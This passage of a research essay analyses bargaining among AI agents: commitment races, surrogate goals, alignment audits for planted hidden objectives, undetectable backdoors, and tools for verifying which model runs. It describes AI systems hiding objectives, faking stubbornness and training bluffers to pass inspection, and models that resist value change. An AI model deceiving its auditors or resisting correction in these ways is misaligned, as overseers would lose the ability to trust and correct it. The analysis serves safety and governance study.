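|---|---|---|
| Simulator goes up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator goes down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better by going left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator goes down and gets 2, while the other player gets 1. But if the simulator is certain to simulate the other player, the other player can go right, knowing the simulator will respond by going up. This raises the other player's payoff to 2 and lowers the simulator's to 1. If simulation is free but optional, the original outcome remains an equilibrium, though a fragile one.

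In Chicken, a driver who always simulates the other driver's program will swerve on finding that it goes straight. They never crash, but the readable driver wins. Likewise, a readable blackmailer can commit to carrying out a threat, and a victim who simulates the blackmailer will then pay. If the victim is the readable one, she can commit never to pay, and a blackmailer who simulates her has no reason to threaten her. One-way transparency therefore favours whoever is easier to read.

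These results assume that the simulator always makes its best response to what it sees. Unlike the floor program, it can't turn down a stubborn program's terms to discourage stubbornness. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. The results also assume that a program can't tell a simulation from the real game, which may become harder to ensure as AI systems grow more capable.

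### Keeping the demands and softening the clash

The main reply to the problem of commitment races is to make clashes between demands less destructive, since some will happen anyway. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on a fair division.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives two main examples. Two sides could bargain as they would have anyway, but agree that if the talks fail they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Alternatively, an agent could give its successor a *surrogate goal*, which is a concern for something the agent itself doesn't care about. The hope is that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will threaten that thing instead. If the successor gives in exactly as often as before, the threatener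 loses nothing by switching, and carrying out the threat doesn't harm anything the original agent valued.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask when agents would adopt such a remedy on their own. In their example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield, they fail to schedule a meeting.

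A *renegotiation program* keeps its original demand but adds a fallback. If the other program also renegotiates, and their original demands would lead to a wasteful outcome, each program proposes a better one. If the proposals match, they adopt that outcome. Otherwise, they keep their original demands. In the example, the assistants could fall back on the third slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players never expect to lose by using such a program if they are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. A more elaborate version lets each program accept a set of outcomes, which can depend on what the other program accepts. Under similar assumptions, players will use versions that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. That payoff is 1 in the scheduling example, and the theory can't guarantee more in general.

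This guarantee does not help in the worked bargaining example. Giving the entire surplus to one side is efficient, so the lowest efficient payoff is zero, the same as the payoff from a failed bargain. The guarantee helps only when failure is worse than giving up the whole surplus. If two states dispute a territory worth 100 and a war would leave each of them with −30, the guarantee raises the worst result from −30 to 0, but it does not ensure that they divide the territory.

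The proof also assumes that players submit their programs simultaneously, read each other's perfectly and know each other's payoffs. They must be willing to renegotiate even when they expect no gain or loss from it, and they need a shared rule for choosing among outcomes that both accept. The assumption about punishment is the most doubtful because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, an agent might bargain harder against any opponent it knows to use these remedies. The Center also reports that the elaborate program invites exploitation by offering its fallback unconditionally. It thinks a conditional offer would fix this but had not confirmed it by April 2026.

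### Whether the remedy rewards stubbornness

Agents that expect a remedy if bargaining fails may demand more, just as people with insurance may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger and considers two conditions that an agent's opponents might impose. *Participation independence* means that an agent's demand doesn't depend on whether its opponent joins in the remedy. *Foreknowledge independence* means that the agent would have made the same demand if it had known in advance that the opponent would not join. An agent that demands 60 per cent from everyone, but would have demanded 50 per cent if it had expected no remedy, satisfies only participation independence.

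Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how a remedy can leave the incentives unchanged. In their version of Chicken, both players get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also make a concession that gives the first player 8 and itself nothing. It would never choose to do this, but the concession has a higher total payoff than any other outcome. By agreeing to use it and share the proceeds, the players can move every payoff halfway towards 5. Each player then gets −2 if both dare and 4 if both swerve, while a lone darer still gets 5 and the other player gets 3. This halves the differences between payoffs, so daring is as tempting as before. In the randomised equilibrium of either version, each player dares one time in six.

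Suppose they had only made the crash less severe, raising each player's payoff from −9 to −2. In the randomised equilibrium, each would then dare 40 per cent of the time. They would crash in 16 per cent of games instead of 3 per cent, and both would be worse off, averaging 2.2 instead of 2.67.

The two agents in the worked bargain can't improve every payoff in proportion by themselves. A 70–30 split and an even split both use the whole surplus, so neither can be made better for both sides, and a proportional change that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged. The agents can still make the outcome less bad when both are stubborn. The table shows what happens to the population when all agents can see each other's types and two stubborn agents who meet each get the payoff in the first column.

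| Payoff from a clash | Stubborn share | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 20% | 0.46 |
| 0 | 40% | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 |

As clashes become less harmful, more agents become stubborn. Raising the clash payoff from −0.5 to 0, as DiGiovanni and colleagues' guarantee would, doubles the share of stubborn agents. Until the clash payoff reaches 0.3, the harm from extra clashes outweighs the benefit of milder ones, so the average payoff falls. The average returns to 0.5 only when the remedy recovers the entire surplus, and by then every agent is stubborn.

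Participation independence doesn't prevent this, because a stubborn agent demands 0.7 from everyone anyway. The increase comes from competition between types, without any agent raising its demand. Foreknowledge independence would prevent it only if the people who chose which agents to deploy also ignored the remedy, which they would have little reason to do.

An outsider could remove this side effect. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on the outcome of their game. In the worked bargain, the agents could sell the right to collect the surplus whenever their demands clash. When 40 per cent of agents are stubborn and a clash pays nothing, 16 per cent of bargains end in a clash, so a buyer would pay up to 0.16 for this right. Sharing that price would raise the agents' average payoff from 0.42 to 0.50. A clash would still earn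 them nothing further, so stubbornness would be no more attractive than before. However, this works only if the buyer sets the price before learning the agents' types and the agents cannot cut the buyer out after a clash and split the surplus themselves.

The table also leaves out the floor program, which never accepts less than half. It would still take over the population at any clash payoff below 0.5, and it would lose less by refusing if that payoff were higher. Raising the clash payoff to remedy failed bargains therefore helps programs that resist stubbornness as well as stubborn ones.

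Permanent goals could block some of these remedies. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. An AI with an unrevisable goal could never adopt one, though it could still use a renegotiation program, which changes how it bargains without changing its goal.

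## Whether code, weights or interpretability reveal what an AI wants

Each agent in the models discussed so far has a definite type, and most of the programs that read one another are a few lines long. A language model has billions of weights and no line of code that specifies its demands, so a rival who obtained every weight would still have to work out what the system wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that people could interpret the goals of early AI systems, but developers now train a network to predict text and then adjust it, for instance by rewarding outputs that people rate highly. The resulting agent pursues goals, but nobody can be sure what they are.

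Publishing an AI's reward would not settle what the AI wants. Hadfield and Koh compare a reward to a contract, which can never cover every situation that may arise. They cite a model that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code. When a user was having trouble with a spouse, the fine-tuned model also suggested hiring an assassin, which the original model did not do. If a developer rewards a negotiating agent for holding out for 70 per cent, a rival who reads the reward learns what the developer was aiming for, but the agent may have learned something else.

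### How well machines could read one another

A more capable system might find things in another AI's weights that people can't. Leskelä doubts that capability alone would be enough, because systems built by current methods could outperform people and still be as tangled inside as a brain. She mentions the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but whose wiring people still mostly didn't understand when she wrote, after years of attempts to emulate the animal. An AI that had to judge another's honesty would probably rely partly on the other's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour, much as people do.

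She answers this doubt by suggesting that agents might redesign themselves to be readable. This implies that the first highly capable systems would be poor at showing what they intended. If readable agents got better deals, later systems would adopt more orderly designs, and reliable commitments would follow.

Leskelä considers two ways an AI could be made understandable to outsiders. For some prediction tasks, many different models do about equally well, and a few of them are simple enough to understand. The same might be true of general intelligence, but she suspects it isn't, particularly where computing power is scarce and rivals are competing. An agent could also consist of separate modules that an outsider could check one at a time. But the parts of an effective agent depend on one another, and the agent might use a trustworthy-looking module for an untrustworthy purpose.

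Both methods restrict the design, so a readable agent may be less capable. Some agents could accept this loss more readily than others. In the earlier example with hidden types, a stubborn player gained about a third of the surplus by opening itself to inspection, so it would still benefit if becoming readable meant losing a quarter of the surplus in every bargain. A flexible player gained nothing by opening up alone, so it would not accept even a small loss.

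### Whether current models have stable preferences

No inspection can reveal a preference that doesn't exist. The best-known evidence that language models have preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They took 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. They then checked how well a single scale of values could account for the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

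Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is ½, for example, the better outcome should win 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models grew. The largest models had cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also had more similar values, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. If this similarity extended to bargaining, an AI could learn something about a rival by examining itself.

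Mazeika and colleagues also found that a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. In larger models, the probe did almost as well as the values fitted directly to the model's answers. So the weights do produce something like a record of the model's preference ranking. But they trained the probes on the model's own answers, so if a model consistently misreported its preferences, the probe would learn the false ones.

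In a test relevant to unrevisable goals, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models ranked large reversals lower. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models resist attempts to change their values.

Later work has questioned how much the choices reveal. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model may say that it is indifferent. They also gave five leading models questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the responses by more than the typical difference between countries. A bargainer must accept or refuse, so forcing a choice is less artificial in a negotiation than in an opinion survey.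 But if a model would call itself indifferent when allowed to, its forced answer is weak evidence that it would give up a deal to get the option it chose.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test. They wrote 100 sets of seven versions of an outcome, each version better than the last in one respect. For example, a set might run from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose the outcome as it improves.

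On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences passed. One small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, and most sequences did trend in the right direction. But when the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time. A negotiator with the same fault would say that 45 per cent is better than 40, and then accept 40 in one deal and reject 45 in another.

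Ajayi and colleagues did not find that coherence rises steadily with model size. The table lists three models from one family, smallest to largest, with the share of sequences that passed for each.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting a model reason before answering helped each of these more than moving from the smallest model to the largest. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had also written the ladders, scored highest, at 80.1 per cent. Models were most consistent about saving lives and species and least consistent about religion and personal freedom, where people also disagree. The test left out outcomes that could improve only in quantity, so it provides little direct evidence about shares of a surplus.

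A model's preferences also depend on the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another was typically 2.47 times as high in the task with the highest rate as in the task with the lowest.

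When the stated task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, but with no stated task it did so for none. An inspector who tested the model only without a stated task would have missed how much weight it could give to keeping an AI as it is. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its estimate of what the user expects, but a rival has to deal with the behaviour in either case.

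The evidence suggests that current models have broad preferences that stay stable across settings, but that the exact rates at which they trade one thing for another vary. A refusal to go below 70 per cent depends on such a rate, because the rate determines when the model prefers no deal to a deal. A developer could still train a model to hold at 70 per cent more consistently than it holds its values in general, but none of these studies tried this.

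Instructing a model may not be enough to set its priorities. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred models' priorities from their decisions in four areas of medical diagnosis. Many models were fairly coherent, but they had significant weaknesses in describing the priorities they acted on and in adopting those a user gave them. A rival who asks an agent for its lowest acceptable share, or reads the instruction meant to set it, may therefore be misled even if nobody intends to deceive him.

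An AI can gain from stubbornness even if it is not always stubborn. In the worked bargain, a flexible agent does better to accept 0.3 than to demand half whenever the chance of a refusal is above 40 per cent. A system that held to its demand for 0.7 in only half of its negotiations would therefore get 0.7 from every flexible opponent that knew this. The opponent needs only an estimate of how often the system holds out in similar negotiations, not evidence of a fixed goal in its weights, though an estimate from a different setting could be badly wrong.

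### What auditors have found

An *alignment audit* investigates whether a model has objectives that its developer doesn't want. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested such audits by giving a model a hidden objective for others to find. They taught the model about flaws in the automated scoring that developers use in training, then trained it to exploit some of them. One supposed flaw was that the scoring favored recipes containing chocolate. The model also exploited flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of scoring well and not just a set of habits.

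Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used a method that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and searched the training data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

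This is good evidence that skilled people with full access can uncover a model's hidden objective. It doesn't provide a value for *p*, because there was only one model. The game also had no comparison group of models without hidden objectives, so it couldn't measure how often auditors would report an objective that wasn't there. Such false alarms can cancel the advantage of stubbornness while stubborn agents are rare. The planted objective had also left traces in the training data, including documents that described the flaws. A hard bargaining line that a model learned by accident might not leave traces that are so easy to search for.

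Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a classifier can hide a behaviour in it that no feasible test of its outputs will detect. For some simple kinds of network, this holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. A clean audit therefore can't be a general proof that nothing is hidden. The result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and concerns responses to special inputs, not the goals of language models. It doesn't mean that hidden objectives usually escape detection, and the three successful teams show that some can be found.

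A bargaining agent might hide a willingness to concede. Its owner would like to show rivals an agent that never yields, but keep a private way to make it yield if they hold firm. The owner would then get the benefits of stubbornness without its main risk. A rival who suspects this has reason to hold firm, so the owner of a stubborn agent has to prove that it has no secret exception, which is harder than showing that it refused an offer of 40 per cent in every test.

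### What a rival would have to believe

Unlike a rival, the teams that found the planted objective were working with the people who had trained the model. Yet the bargaining advantage depends entirely on what the rival believes. If a developer's auditors discover that its negotiator will never accept less than 70 per cent, and no one else hears about it, the negotiator gains nothing.

Rivals could rely on the auditors' report. If an audit correctly identifies a stubborn agent 90 per cent of the time, and rivals believe three such reports in four, they recognise the agent 67.5 per cent of the time. That is below the 71 per cent at which stubbornness starts to spread in the worked bargain. Rivals have some reason to doubt the report, because the developer pays for the audit and profits if they think its agent can't back down. Better interpretability would make the audit more accurate, but wouldn't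 necessarily make rivals more likely to believe it.

The developer could instead give the rival the same access as its auditors. But the rival could then copy the system and run it through thousands of practice negotiations to look for weaknesses unrelated to its firmness. A developer might accept that risk for a small agent built for one negotiation. Leskelä suggests training such an agent in the open, so that the other side can follow each step. The auditing game's results suggest that seeing the training data could help a good deal. But Leskelä warns that carrying out what an agent has agreed may require a more general system, which would be as hard to read as before.

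A rival must also be willing to examine the AI. Leskelä argues that checking another agent's intentions takes effort and usually some cooperation from both sides. Two agents that want to trade will share the work, but the target of a threat has little reason to help make it believable. Similarly, a kidnapper could hardly get a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. She concludes that complex verification methods favour promises over threats, with an exception for crude automatic devices that anyone can understand.

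An agent's demand for 70 per cent is partly a threat and partly an offer, because its rival wants the deal but not the terms. The rival would inspect the agent if he feared losing the deal, but would prefer not to if he thought his ignorance might force the agent to settle for less. So even if interpretability became inexpensive and accurate, agents that wanted to cooperate might use it more than agents that faced a stubborn opponent.

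### When deception improves along with inspection

Leskelä considers it a fundamental question how many resources it takes to hide intentions carefully, compared with detecting that someone has hidden them. Most evolutionary models leave this question out by fixing *p* in advance. In Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive evolves too. A successful deceiver learns the other player's preferences and can make that player believe anything about what the deceiver will do.

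Let *k* be the fitness cost of a given level of sophistication, and *q* the chance that an agent at that level deceives an opponent at the lowest level. The effective cost of deception, *c*, is the smallest value of *k*/*q* at any higher level. Now suppose that everyone takes an efficient action and gets π, and that an agent could gain *g* by departing from it while the others carried on. A deceiver gets π + *g* if it succeeds. If it fails, it gets at most π, because agents that see its preferences can punish it. Its average payoff is therefore at most

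π + *qg* − *k*,

which is no better than π as long as *g* is no larger than *k*/*q*. This has to hold at every level of sophistication, so an efficient outcome is stable only if *g* is no larger than *c*. When it is stable, nobody invests in deception, because there is nothing to gain from it. Auditors who never caught a deceptive AI might therefore be living in a world where deception didn't pay, or they might be missing it.

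The condition affects cooperation and bargaining differently. Cooperation in the earlier prisoner's dilemma requires the effective cost of deception to be at least 1. In a bargain where both sides demand half, *g* is zero, because anyone who demanded more would get nothing. An even split can therefore be stable no matter how low that cost is. The agents that uphold the split punish anyone who departs from it. In Heller and Mohlin's example, they do so by insisting on the whole surplus.

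Heller and Mohlin also consider agents that see each other's preferences only with probability *p*, even when neither is deceiving the other. An outcome that is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium, such as the even split, can be stable at any value of *p*. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can't be stable at any *p* below 1, even if deception carries an extremely large penalty. They suggest that such cases may need a weaker definition of stability. Taken at face value, the result means that even very good inspection wouldn't make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma, though an even split could be stable with no inspection at all.

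The flexible agents in the worked bargain punish no one, but they give way to opponents that seem stubborn, so an agent can gain by faking stubbornness. The same comparison of gain with cost applies. In the population where 40 per cent of agents were stubborn, a perfect fake gained 0.12 per bargain, so faking is worthwhile if its cost divided by its chance of success is below 0.12. If faking costs 0.02 per bargain, inspection has to expose more than five in six fakes to make faking unprofitable.

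Software can make the inspector's job much harder, because a developer can train a convincing bluffer once and use it everywhere, while a person has to bluff again in every negotiation. If training costs as much as 1,000 of these surpluses and copies of the system negotiate a million deals, the cost per deal is 0.001 of a surplus. Faking is then profitable as long as at least one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

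Copying also helps the inspector, because a bluff that one rival exposed and published would fail everywhere. If each inspection has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the bluff, the chance that 100 inspections all miss it is about 0.6 per cent. But inspectors who all use the same method will tend to miss the same things, so later inspections add little. For exposure to keep up as faking gets easier, rivals would need varied methods and a way to share their findings.

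Programs that refuse to take less than half also need protection from impostors. A flexible agent that passed for such a program would get an even split from every real one, so impostors could multiply by chance until stubbornness became an advantage again. The views that transparency rewards stubbornness and that it rewards conditional commitments therefore both depend on inspection that can expose a fake.

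Heller and Mohlin treat hiding preferences and reading them as a single trait, so in their model equally sophisticated agents can always read each other's preferences. That simplification is useful for people, because both abilities probably depend on general intelligence. But AI developers could train the two skills separately, and Leskelä expects systems with different histories to have different blind spots. Two equally capable systems might both be good at hiding their preferences and bad at reading each other's.

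The level of observability may also never settle. When deception is easy enough to undermine an efficient outcome, Heller and Mohlin find that most games have no stable state. They conjecture that the population in such a game might cycle endlessly between periods when almost everyone is naive and behaves efficiently and periods when deceivers have entered. In a population of AI systems, an advance in interpretability could favor honest systems for a while, until developers learned to train deceptive systems that passed the new tests.

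## Whether inspection can show that a goal will not be changed

Even an inspector who can expose every bluff learns only about the weights she has examined. She may establish on Monday that a company's AI negotiator prefers no deal to a share below 70 per cent, but the company can retrain it on Tuesday. A rival who knows this may turn down the remaining 30 per cent and wait for the company to do so. The company needs nobody's consent to retrain its AI, whereas Schelling's house buyer could escape his bet only if the third party released him.

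The rival doesn't have to be certain that the goal is fixed. In the worked bargain, accepting 0.3 is better than holding out for half if there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the AI will keep to its demand. The AI also needs to keep to it only until the talks end. But the rival must have some reason to believe that it will, and the AI's present goal doesn't provide one.

### How a displayed goal can lapse

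The company can abandon its demand in at least five ways. It can quietly hand the negotiation to a different model, fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it accepts half, or rewrite the instructions the model receives before each negotiation. It can also let the model refuse an offer and then have a director sign the deal anyway. Finally, it can replace the model with a newer one, which matters most for agreements meant to last for years. Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so in the other four cases the inspector could return, find the weights unchanged, and still be wrong about what the company will do.

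Some services run models that differ from the ones they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced outputs statistically incompatible with the developer's reference weights. A model's name is therefore weak evidence of what is running. A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive, because operators can save money by running a smaller or compressed model.

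Publishing the weights solves only part of this problem. Rivals can then study the model for as long as they like and compare their findings, and the company can't withdraw every copy. But the company doesn't have to keep using those weights, and anyone else can alter them. If 100 firms run copies of a published inflexible model, a rival who recognises the model still doesn't know which firms have made theirs more flexible. Keeping the weights private means fewer people can change them, but the owner still can, and the rival is waiting for the owner to change its mind.

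### Binding the owner behind the agent

Economists study the same problem under the name *strategic delegation*, in which a principal hires an agent whose contract gives him different incentives from hers. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed in *Observable Contracts* (1991) that when everyone knows the contracts, delegation can make any efficient outcome the only equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats.

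*Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) uses a small bargaining game to show what happens when a principal can change her agent's contract. A proposer has 3 units, offers the responder either 1 or 2, and keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder acting for herself would accept either offer, so the proposer offers 1. But the responder, as principal, can hire an agent whose contract pays him only if he rejects an offer of 1 or accepts an offer of 2. If the proposer knows that this contract is final, she offers 2.

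If the responder and her agent can rewrite the contract at no cost after the proposer has moved, the proposer makes the low offer. Refusing it would leave the responder with nothing, so she and the agent agree on new terms under which he accepts. The proposer expects this, and the responder ends up with 1, the same as if she had not hired an agent. Gerratana and Koçkesen point out that this happens whether or not the proposer can see the contract. Even a perfectly observable contract doesn't help the responder here, because she can revise it after the proposer has seen it.

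Katz (1991) found in *Game-Playing Agents* that contracts hidden from outsiders don't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of managing an agent, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. When those conditions fail, as they typically do, terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent.

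A contract that its parties can secretly replace is similar to one that outsiders never saw, because outsiders know only its earlier terms. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a 1995 model by Caillaud and colleagues in which a principal announces a contract and may then renegotiate it in secret. Two factors determine whether the announcement has any commitment value: whether more action by one side makes the other want to do more or less, and whether each side's actions help or harm the other. The same two factors determine whether optimism or pessimism spreads in Heifetz and colleagues' model.

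The timing of a revision matters too. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies two competing firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts until the contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the owners can use them to reach the highest joint profit. So a developer loses nothing by retraining its negotiator many times before showing it to a rival, but changes made later or in secret can undermine the commitment.

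Some commitments survive because renegotiation is difficult. In another version of Gerratana and Koçkesen's game, the responder can see whether her agent accepted, but not which offer he received. The agent keeps the responder's share of the deal and owes her 2 if he accepts an offer, or 0.5 if he refuses. A low offer brings in only 1, so he would lose 1 by accepting and 0.5 by refusing. He would like easier terms, but he can't prove that the offer was low. If the responder suspects that he got the high offer and wants to keep more of it, she refuses to renegotiate. The proposer knows this and makes the high offer.

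This protection doesn't hold in every game. In a similar game by Gerratana and Koçkesen, the agent can propose new terms that benefit his principal whichever move the other side made, so she agrees and the commitment collapses. The protection may also be weaker for AI agents than for human ones. A human agent can negotiate in private, but an operator can usually keep a full record of what her AI agent receives, so she would see the low offer herself and know to give way.

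Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argue that even a secret contract can commit a principal if the other side sees that he has paid to hire someone. In their example, a responder would get $1 by acting for himself, and $5 if the proposer thought he would refuse anything lower. He wouldn't pay an agent just to accept $1, so the proposer infers that the agent has been told to refuse less than $5, and offers $5. The model assumes that the contract can't be renegotiated once the game begins and that the agent has no other use. A company might deploy an AI negotiator just to save on salaries, so its rival could infer much less from seeing one.

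### What technical tools can prove

A rival would want to know that the model it inspected is the one negotiating, that the model will behave as it did under inspection, and that nobody will change or bypass it before the talks end. The available tools can verify some of these things better than others.

| Tool | Identity | Behaviour | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Yes, if the chip is secure | No | Only if no one can make a deal without the chip |
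| Cryptographic proof | Yes, for each output it covers | No | No |
| Statistical test | Probably, across many outputs | Only for the requests sampled | No |
| Tamper-resistant training | No | No | It makes some changes more expensive |
| Smart contract | No | Only for actions it controls | Yes, for its own terms |

*Trusted hardware* is a chip that holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement of which program and weights it has loaded. The rival compares this statement with a digital fingerprint of the weights it inspected. The chip adds little to the cost of running the model, but the rival has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The owner can switch the chip off, and usually controls the building it is in.

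The chip would provide some permanence if it held the only key that could sign a deal and released that key only to the inspected model. The company and its rival could place the chip with a neutral custodian and require both their signatures for any change. Then the company could no longer concede by swapping models. But its directors could still sign a contract on paper, unless they had also given up the legal power to do so.

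Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip. They let an operator prove that a particular set of weights produced an output, without revealing the weights or making the rival repeat the computation. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that proof methods could handle models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at 10 to 20 times the normal running time. That would be too expensive for every message a popular service sends. If the multiple were the same for much larger models, it might be acceptable for a single large bargain, because raising a computing bill from $100 to $2,000 would hardly matter in a deal worth millions. The main obstacle to using proofs in important negotiations is that a proof covers a computation that has already taken place, and the next offer may come from a different model.

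*Statistical tests* don't need the operator's cooperation. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses only the text a service returns and a copy of the claimed model's weights. The auditor uses the claimed model to measure how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it, adjusts for the randomness setting that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. A test with 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in service charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

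Mei and colleagues tested 26 services that appeared honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. When a different model answered a tenth of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Detection was worst when the substitute was closely related to the claimed model. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate never exceeded 7 per cent, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. These are a company's results for its own method. They suggest that a copy fine-tuned only to accept a smaller share could be very hard to detect.

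The test can sometimes reveal a change of instructions. One service openly adds its own instructions, and the test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent of audits with long ones. However, Mei and colleagues designed the test to tolerate ordinary default instructions, because honest services use them too.

These tests are designed to catch operators who substitute models to save money, which requires replacing many answers. An operator who wants to escape a commitment needs to replace only the answer that accepts a lower offer. The four main versions of the test flagged a substitution only after more than five to eight suspicious answers in 200, so they would rarely detect a single replacement. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that an operator may recognise suspicious-looking requests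 and send them to the genuine model, so an auditor's questions need to look like ordinary traffic. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that Cai and colleagues reached a broader conclusion, that software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

*Tamper-resistant training* is meant to make later fine-tuning either fail to change some trait or ruin the model's other abilities. Researchers have mainly wanted it for keeping dangerous abilities out of published models, but a developer could try to protect a bargaining goal in the same way. A rival would find this protection hard to verify, because it could show that the training methods it tried had failed to change the goal, but not that every method would fail.

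Such protection is best thought of as the price of making the model more flexible. Suppose the surplus is $100 million and the rival will agree only to an even split. Giving way is worth $50 million to the company, so the protection deters it only if changing the model would cost more than that. The company must also have no cheaper way to accept the split. Since it could load a different model or send a human negotiator, protecting one set of weights does little by itself to hold the company to its demand.

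*Smart contracts* bind the owner more directly. The company could deposit $60 million with a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, and the program would destroy the money if the company accepted less than 70 per cent. The company would then lose more than it gained by giving way. This improves on Schelling's bet because it involves no third party to persuade or buy off.

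The program can respond only to the information it receives, which Sun and colleagues stress may not reflect reality. The two companies could record a 70–30 split and then move $20 million back through an inflated payment for something else. Both would end up with $50 million, and the deposit would be safe. A rival who expected this would have less reason to accept 30 per cent.

Sun and colleagues describe further weaknesses. The people who decide the order of transactions on a blockchain can see other parties' commitments, simulate the outcomes and insert their own transactions first. An attacker racing to commit first could also flood the network so that a competing commitment arrives too late. In 2023, most real systems relied on monitoring and penalties because proofs were expensive. Penalties work poorly when a single breach can be worth far more than the amounts usually at stake, as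 could easily happen in a bargain between large firms or states.

Of these tools, the smart contract comes closest to showing permanence, but it doesn't depend on the AI's goal. The deposit would bind the company just as firmly if it sent a human negotiator or an AI that only wanted to obey. The company's money makes the demand credible, so a reader of the contract doesn't need to inspect any weights.

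A company could instead rely on its reputation for never overruling its negotiators. That can work when it expects many more bargains of similar size. But its record in small bargains is poor evidence of how it will act in a large one because, as Leskelä points out, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later.

### How long digital systems could keep a goal

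Outsiders may be unable to verify that a goal is permanent, even when it is. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

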